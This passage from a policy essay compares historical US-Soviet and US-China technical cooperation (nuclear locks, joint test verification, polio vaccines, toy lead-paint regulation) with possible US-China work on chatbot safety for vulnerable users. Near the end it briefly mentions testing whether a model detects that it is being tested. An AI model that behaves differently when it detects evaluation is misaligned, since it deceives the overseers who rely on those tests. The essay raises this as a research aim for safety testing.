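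Russia received far more help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American specialists worked at Russian nuclear sites on fences, alarms and systems for tracking uranium and plutonium. They had already started getting to know their Russian counterparts.

RAND cites the locks in arguing for early contact between AI experts. The help to Russia supports that argument better than the events of 1962 do, because in 1962 a speech was enough. A crisis guide for chatbots is like the simple idea in that speech, since a competent company can read it and build its own version. A trained classifier is more like the advanced lock, because sharing it is a risk for both the owner and the recipient.

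The Americans shared the idea of the locks to protect themselves. That motive applies less to chatbots, because a Chinese chatbot that handles a suicidal user badly mostly harms people in China.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 neither country had ratified it. The Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure the force of an explosion.

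The Soviet side preferred to measure the size of an underground nuclear explosion from a distance, by the shaking of the ground. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface send electrical pulses down the cable and time their return to find how much of it is still intact. A bigger explosion shortens the cable faster.

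At their December 1987 summit, the two governments decided to settle the argument by experiment, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). In what they called the Joint Verification Experiment, each would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the explosion. The United States held its test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet Union held its test near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14.

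The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the measuring equipment. American participants were often surprised at how well the two technical teams got on. The Soviet hosts invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and bore the hole to American standards, so US military transport planes flew the rig across thousands of miles of Soviet territory.

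Both sides let foreigners onto some of their most secret land and disclosed the size of an explosion without revealing how their bombs worked. The cable measured only the shock wave in the surrounding rock, which is why the White House could call the method nonintrusive.

The two governments wanted different things from the experiment. After the second test, the White House said the results should allow the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Mikhail Gorbachev wanted progress toward a complete ban on testing, and the dispute over measurement was in the way. The protocol they agreed on afterward allowed both cables and seismic stations for the larger tests, so neither side had to give up its preferred method.

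Comparing the methods made it possible to agree on verification, and the treaty came into force in 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Defenders of gradual cooperation can cite this as a strong and unusually concrete example of technical work removing a political obstacle.

Scientists acting unofficially cooperated before the two governments did. From 1986, American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up three monitoring stations around the Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk with colleagues from a Moscow institute. They later set off three large chemical explosions to see how well the stations could detect them. The work gave researchers data that the governments had been arguing about but did not have, and it made the presence of Americans near the test site less strange.

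The same approach would suit a dispute about chatbots. If Chinese regulators said a companion app handled suicidal teenagers well and American clinicians disagreed, teams from both countries could watch the same 200 test conversations, score them by their own methods and compare results. They would learn whether they disagreed about the chatbot or about how to judge it, and the company wouldn't have to show anyone how its model worked.

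### Polio and smallpox

Polio mostly struck children, so US-Soviet work on a polio vaccine is the closest Cold War parallel to protecting young chatbot users. Albert Sabin, an American virologist, had developed an oral vaccine from weakened live virus, but he had trouble finding enough unvaccinated children for a large trial at home because millions of Americans had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. The Soviet Union had growing polio outbreaks and needed a vaccine that was cheap to make and easy to give.

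Sabin and the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov visited each other's countries in 1956 with their governments' approval, according to Newsday. In 1958 the two governments signed the Lacy-Zarubin Agreement on exchanges in science, technology and the arts, which gave public health work a formal structure. TheArticle's *The vaccine and the Iron Curtain* repeats a story that Soviet authorities refused permission until Anastas Mikoyan, a Politburo member whom Chumakov knew, supported the project.

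Sabin refused to patent the vaccine and gave Chumakov the information needed to produce it. Accounts of how many people were vaccinated in the Soviet Union range from 16.5 million children (TheArticle) to nearly 100 million people (a Santa Clara University exhibit). The lower figure probably covers the early trials, and the higher one the mass campaign that followed. Chumakov later exported the vaccine to more than 60 countries.

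The vaccine came from the United States, but Hungary added it to its national program four years before the United States did, according to *Sabin saves the day*, a history of polio vaccination in Hungary. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) sent Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale virologist, to examine the Soviet trials, and her favorable report helped persuade American doctors to trust the results. Franklin (2020), in *A Cold War vaccine*, credits the collaboration with leading to the near elimination of polio worldwide.

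Horstmann's visit is a useful precedent for checking Chinese data on chatbots. If ByteDance reported that calls to guardians saved lives, American officials would doubt the claim even if it were honest. They would find it much more believable if an outside specialist could inspect the records in China, and no conversations would have to leave the country.

The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and donated a great deal of vaccine, and an American, D.A. Henderson, later led the WHO's campaign. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

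This work did little to restrain either government elsewhere. The two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba soon after the polio trials ended. The smallpox case is worse because the Soviet Union planned to spread a disease it had spent years working with the United States to eradicate. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program to make them. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that program who moved to the United States, said it had prepared smallpox for use as a weapon.

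Doctors did sometimes use their research contacts to cooperate on harder subjects. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet counterpart Yevgeny Chazov knew each other through research on sudden cardiac death. In 1980 they helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. It is much harder to show that their cooperation changed either government's weapons policy.

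### Lead paint and other dangerous products

The most direct precedent also involves the United States, China and children. In April 2004 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and China's quality inspection agency, AQSIQ, signed an agreement to exchange scientific, technical and regulatory information. The CPSC also wanted Chinese manufacturers to understand American safety rules.

It didn't prevent the toy recalls of 2007. Lead can damage a child's brain, and the United States had banned lead paint on toys since 1978. In the agreement of September 11, 2007, the Chinese agency promised to act immediately to eliminate lead paint from exported toys (CPSC, *U.S. and Chinese Product Safety Agencies Announce Agreement*, 2007).

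Wei Chuanzhong, the agency's deputy head, blamed a poor understanding of American standards, which had let paint suppliers sell lead paint to factories making toys for Mattel and others. According to CTV News' *China to ban lead paint on toys exported to U.S*, the two agencies also agreed to discuss recalls monthly, and the Chinese side would help trace dangerous products.

Over the next few years the cooperation became fairly routine. American and Chinese officials held monthly video conferences and set up working groups on products such as fireworks, cigarette lighters and all-terrain vehicles. The US Food and Drug Administration opened offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in late 2008, after separate scandals over Chinese food and drug ingredients. The CPSC opened its only foreign office in Beijing in January 2011, with two professional staff. Inez Tenenbaum, then the commission's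 chair, said that October that the two agencies had trained more than 6,000 industry representatives in a year, in person or online (CPSC's *U.S. China Product Safety Summit, Opening Remarks* (2012)).

They still disagreed about some things. In 2009 Wei complained that strict American "technical barriers" treated Chinese exports unfairly, and Tenenbaum replied that the same rules applied to everyone. Two years later she was still pressing Chinese companies, some of them state-owned, to help thousands of American families whose homes contained defective Chinese drywall. It was easier to agree on preventing accidents than on compensating people already harmed. A family whose child had been harmed by a Chinese chatbot could have the same difficulty getting compensation.

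The cooperation extended to new hazards. In January 2010 Tenenbaum warned Asian manufacturers not to replace lead with cadmium, another toxic metal, and AQSIQ soon gave the same warning. The two agencies already had a working relationship, so the Americans did not need a new agreement to get a quick response.

### What the recall figures show

Recalls of Chinese-made products fell by 42 percent, from a record 352 in fiscal 2008 to 204 in fiscal 2009. Recalls of products from everywhere else rose by 48 percent, to 98. These figures come from China Business Review's *Product Safety Summit Shows Value of Cooperation*, by Michael Wagner, a lawyer and delegate to the 2009 US-China summit.

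The Toy Book's *CPSC Issues New Report on Toy Safety System Effectiveness* reported that the commission's counts of toy recalls also fell. These counts cover toys from every country, but China made 89 percent of the toys the United States imported in 2010.

| Fiscal year | Toy recalls | Recalls for lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 172 | 19 |
| 2009 | 50 | 14 |
| 2010 | 46 | 3 |
| 2011 | 34 | 4 |
| 2012 | 38 | 3 |
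| 2013 | 31 | 0 |

Toy recalls had their biggest drop between 2008 and 2009, falling by 122, but lead recalls fell by only five, which weakens the case for crediting the 2007 agreement. Tenenbaum's speech gave a slightly different series, with nine lead recalls in 2009, which would make the fall ten. Wagner's toy figures differ much more. He counted just over 80 toys recalled in fiscal 2008, nearly half of them for lead, and 40 in 2009, 15 of them for lead. On his count, lead explains more than half of the total decline. The sources don't explain the difference, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

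The table also has no proper baseline. It starts with fiscal 2008, which began in October 2007, at the height of the scandal and a few weeks after the two agencies signed the lead agreement. Companies and inspectors were then searching hard for dangerous toys, including ones already in shops, so some decline was likely once they had found them.

Other things changed at the same time. A 2008 American law required independent testing of children's products and lowered the limits on lead, and Wagner writes that many observers thought the approaching limits played a key role. Wei said that China had closed thousands of factories that failed to meet Chinese requirements and was inspecting more goods before they shipped. The recession slowed trade in 2009, but it can't explain the whole decline, because imports from China recovered in 2010 while toy recalls stayed low.

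Cooperation probably helped mainly by making the new law easier to obey. Factory owners in Guangdong had to know the American limit to meet it, and they learned it at the training. But without the law, they would have had less reason to attend.

### How the cooperation ended

The two agencies kept meeting long after relations between their governments had worsened. In April 2024, American, Chinese and European officials met in Hangzhou and agreed to work on unsafe products sold through online marketplaces. They planned to meet again in the United States in 2026, according to CPSC's *The 8th Trilateral Summit on Consumer Product Safety* (2024).

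The American side then withdrew in stages. In November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, the commissioners voted 3-2 to move training for foreign companies toward online sessions, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Ops Plan Aims for Limited Travel for International Programs* (2024). The chairman at the time opposed the cut in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric*, calling it "unnecessary and dramatic" and arguing that it would make dangerous products harder to catch in ports and shops.

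In January 2026 the commission announced that it had ended the three-way talks because they risked "diluting American safety standards" (CPSC (2026)). It had also closed its office for training foreign businesses. The announcement does not name the Beijing office, and an undated CPSC page still describes that office as open, so its status is unclear. The two agencies do not appear to have resumed their talks since.

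The commission gave a serious reason for its harder line. Since 2017, Chinese goods have made up about a third of the imports it oversees but more than three quarters of the violations. Relative to their share of imports, they had about six times as many violations as goods from other countries. Inspectors look harder at shipments they already suspect, which probably exaggerates the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

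Lead in toys also remains a problem. American authorities seized nearly 1.6 million dangerous or illegal toys in fiscal 2024, about 101,900 of them for excessive lead, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2024). These seizures were not limited to Chinese toys. They also can't be compared with recalls, because one recall may cover a million toys and seized toys never reached shops.

Part of the problem now comes from sellers the old agreements were not designed to cover. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank where Castro works, cites a Toy Association study in which more than 70 percent of toys bought from the online marketplaces Shein and Temu failed at least one laboratory safety test (*CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories*, 2026). The association represents toy companies that compete with these sellers. ITIF also notes that some Chinese product-safety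 laws are stricter than American ones, and suspects that the marketplaces neglect safety abroad because they want to grow quickly. Chinese companion apps have a similar incentive to neglect safety abroad, since the Interim Measures do not protect their foreign users.

Shared testing can also produce unreliable results. Five days before announcing the end of the talks, the commission withdrew accreditation from four Chinese laboratories. It said they had issued unreliable or falsified reports, hidden their loss of accreditation elsewhere, or certified products that later failed independent tests (CPSC (2026)). If companies exchange only the results of their chatbot tests, somebody will have to repeat a sample of the tests to check them.

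The United States gave up its easy, established cooperation with China on children's products in the same year that the two governments opened a dialogue on some of the hardest questions in AI. The AI talks were not based on the cooperation on toys, and losing it did not prevent them.

### The four cases compared

| | Nuclear locks | Joint Verification Experiment | Polio and smallpox | Product safety |
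|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The idea of a coded lock | Access to two tests and their measurements | Vaccines, production methods and trial results | Rules, recall notices and training |
| Withheld | Lock and weapon designs | Weapon designs | Very little about the vaccines | No strategic secrets involved |
| American motive | Prevent an unauthorized Soviet launch | Win acceptance of its measuring method | Test Sabin's vaccine and fight disease | Keep dangerous goods out |
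| Rival's motive | Control its own weapons | Clear the way to a test ban | Stop outbreaks | Protect its exports |
| Result | Soviet locks, though the American contribution is uncertain | A treaty in force in 1990 | Widespread vaccination; smallpox eradicated | Fewer recalls, with several possible causes |
| Spread to harder subjects | Little clear evidence | Yes, to nuclear security in Russia | Between some doctors, not governments | To other products only |

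In all four cases, each side had a reason to act that did not depend on liking or trusting the other. Their motives could differ. China wanted to keep selling toys, the United States wanted safe ones, and getting factories to stop using lead paint served both purposes. Chatbots offer a similar opportunity if Chinese companies want foreign parents to trust their apps.

The rivals could also share useful knowledge without revealing secrets. The Soviet Union learned that American bombs had locks without learning how the bombs worked, and the cable at Semipalatinsk measured an explosion without revealing the weapon's design. China's request for more advanced help ran into difficulties partly because useful knowledge is harder to separate from secrets when the technology is complex.

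Political permission mattered even when scientists did the work. Chumakov seems to have needed Mikoyan's permission, the nuclear scientists needed a summit, and the toy regulators' talks stopped when new leaders took over the American agency. A government can likewise treat a suicide-prevention protocol as political, even though a clinician may think it obviously isn't.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

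The United States had a great deal of power over Chinese toymakers because they depended on its market and it could stop their goods at the border. Tenenbaum could offer training while her inspectors turned shipments away. American officials have no such power over a Chinese model that anyone can download. App stores are the closest equivalent to border control, since Apple or Google could remove a companion app that failed a safety test.

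Knowing how to make Sabin's polio vaccine did not help the Soviet Union build missiles. Most advice on responding to suicidal users is nearly as safe to share, but methods for tracking a user's mood over months are not. The vaccine also protected children in Moscow and Cincinnati in the same way, whereas a reply to a user in crisis has to suit the user's language, family and local health service.

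Financial incentives also differ. Sabin gave away his patent rights, and preventing polio didn't lose any company customers. A companion app's owner could accept the science on dependence and still not want to apply it, because dependent users are profitable. Regulators solved the equivalent problem with toys by banning lead for every manufacturer.

The nuclear scientists had something much simpler to measure, because an explosion has one yield and both teams could watch it happen. Clinicians often disagree about the same chatbot reply, and the company may change the model soon afterward. The clinicians would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, then record which version they tested.

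### Whether cooperation spread

The Joint Verification Experiment is the best evidence that cooperation on a narrow question can lead to cooperation on more sensitive ones. It gave scientists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories their first chance to meet and work together, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. When the Soviet Union collapsed three years later and left its nuclear material poorly guarded, some of these scientists already knew whom to contact. They moved from measuring explosions to the more sensitive job of protecting bomb material.

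Political events helped the scientists bring this about. The governments agreed on the experiment at the summit where Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, so a very hard agreement came before the narrow technical one. Later, the Soviet collapse gave both sides an urgent common problem, and Russian laboratories badly needed American money. Earlier contacts made the cooperation quicker and easier, but probably would not have been enough without those events. Russia ended most of the joint security work at its sites in 2014, as relations broke down over Ukraine.

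The US-China nuclear relationship is a less encouraging example. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to the field and was eager to learn, while the United States led in everything. The two countries worked together despite this inequality, which is relevant to fears that a rival will gain more from cooperation. After cooperation broke off in 1999, they gradually resumed work on nuclear security, and in 2016 they opened a joint training center outside Beijing.

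Strategic competition then "derailed official engagement on nuclear security" again, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers. NTI's unofficial dialogue still met at the same center in July 2026. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers also kept up technical work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, including on terrorist threats. They could build on long relationships between the two countries' scientists. Personal contacts therefore seem to outlast official programs and make those programs easier to restart, but they can't keep governments cooperating once the governments no longer want to.

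The cases most like user protection led to the least cooperation on other issues, which matters for anyone who wants to begin there. The polio and toy safety efforts were both about children and produced useful cooperation, but neither led the governments to agree on weapons. Cooperation on the nuclear experiment spread further, but it was about weapons from the start, and the next task needed many of the same people. Haas expected cooperation to spread when one task could not succeed without the next, and lead could be removed from toys without an agreement on missiles.

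If the aim is to help the talks on catastrophic risks, this is a reason to focus on testing methods that both kinds of work need, such as ways to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested.

The toy case also suggests how to protect shared work on chatbots if relations between the two governments break down. Officials could cancel the training sessions and summits, but the American limits on lead stayed in force after the talks ended. Clinicians could publish each guide and test as they finished it, and regulators could put the best parts into their own rules. Users in both countries would then still benefit from the finished work if either government stopped the meetings.
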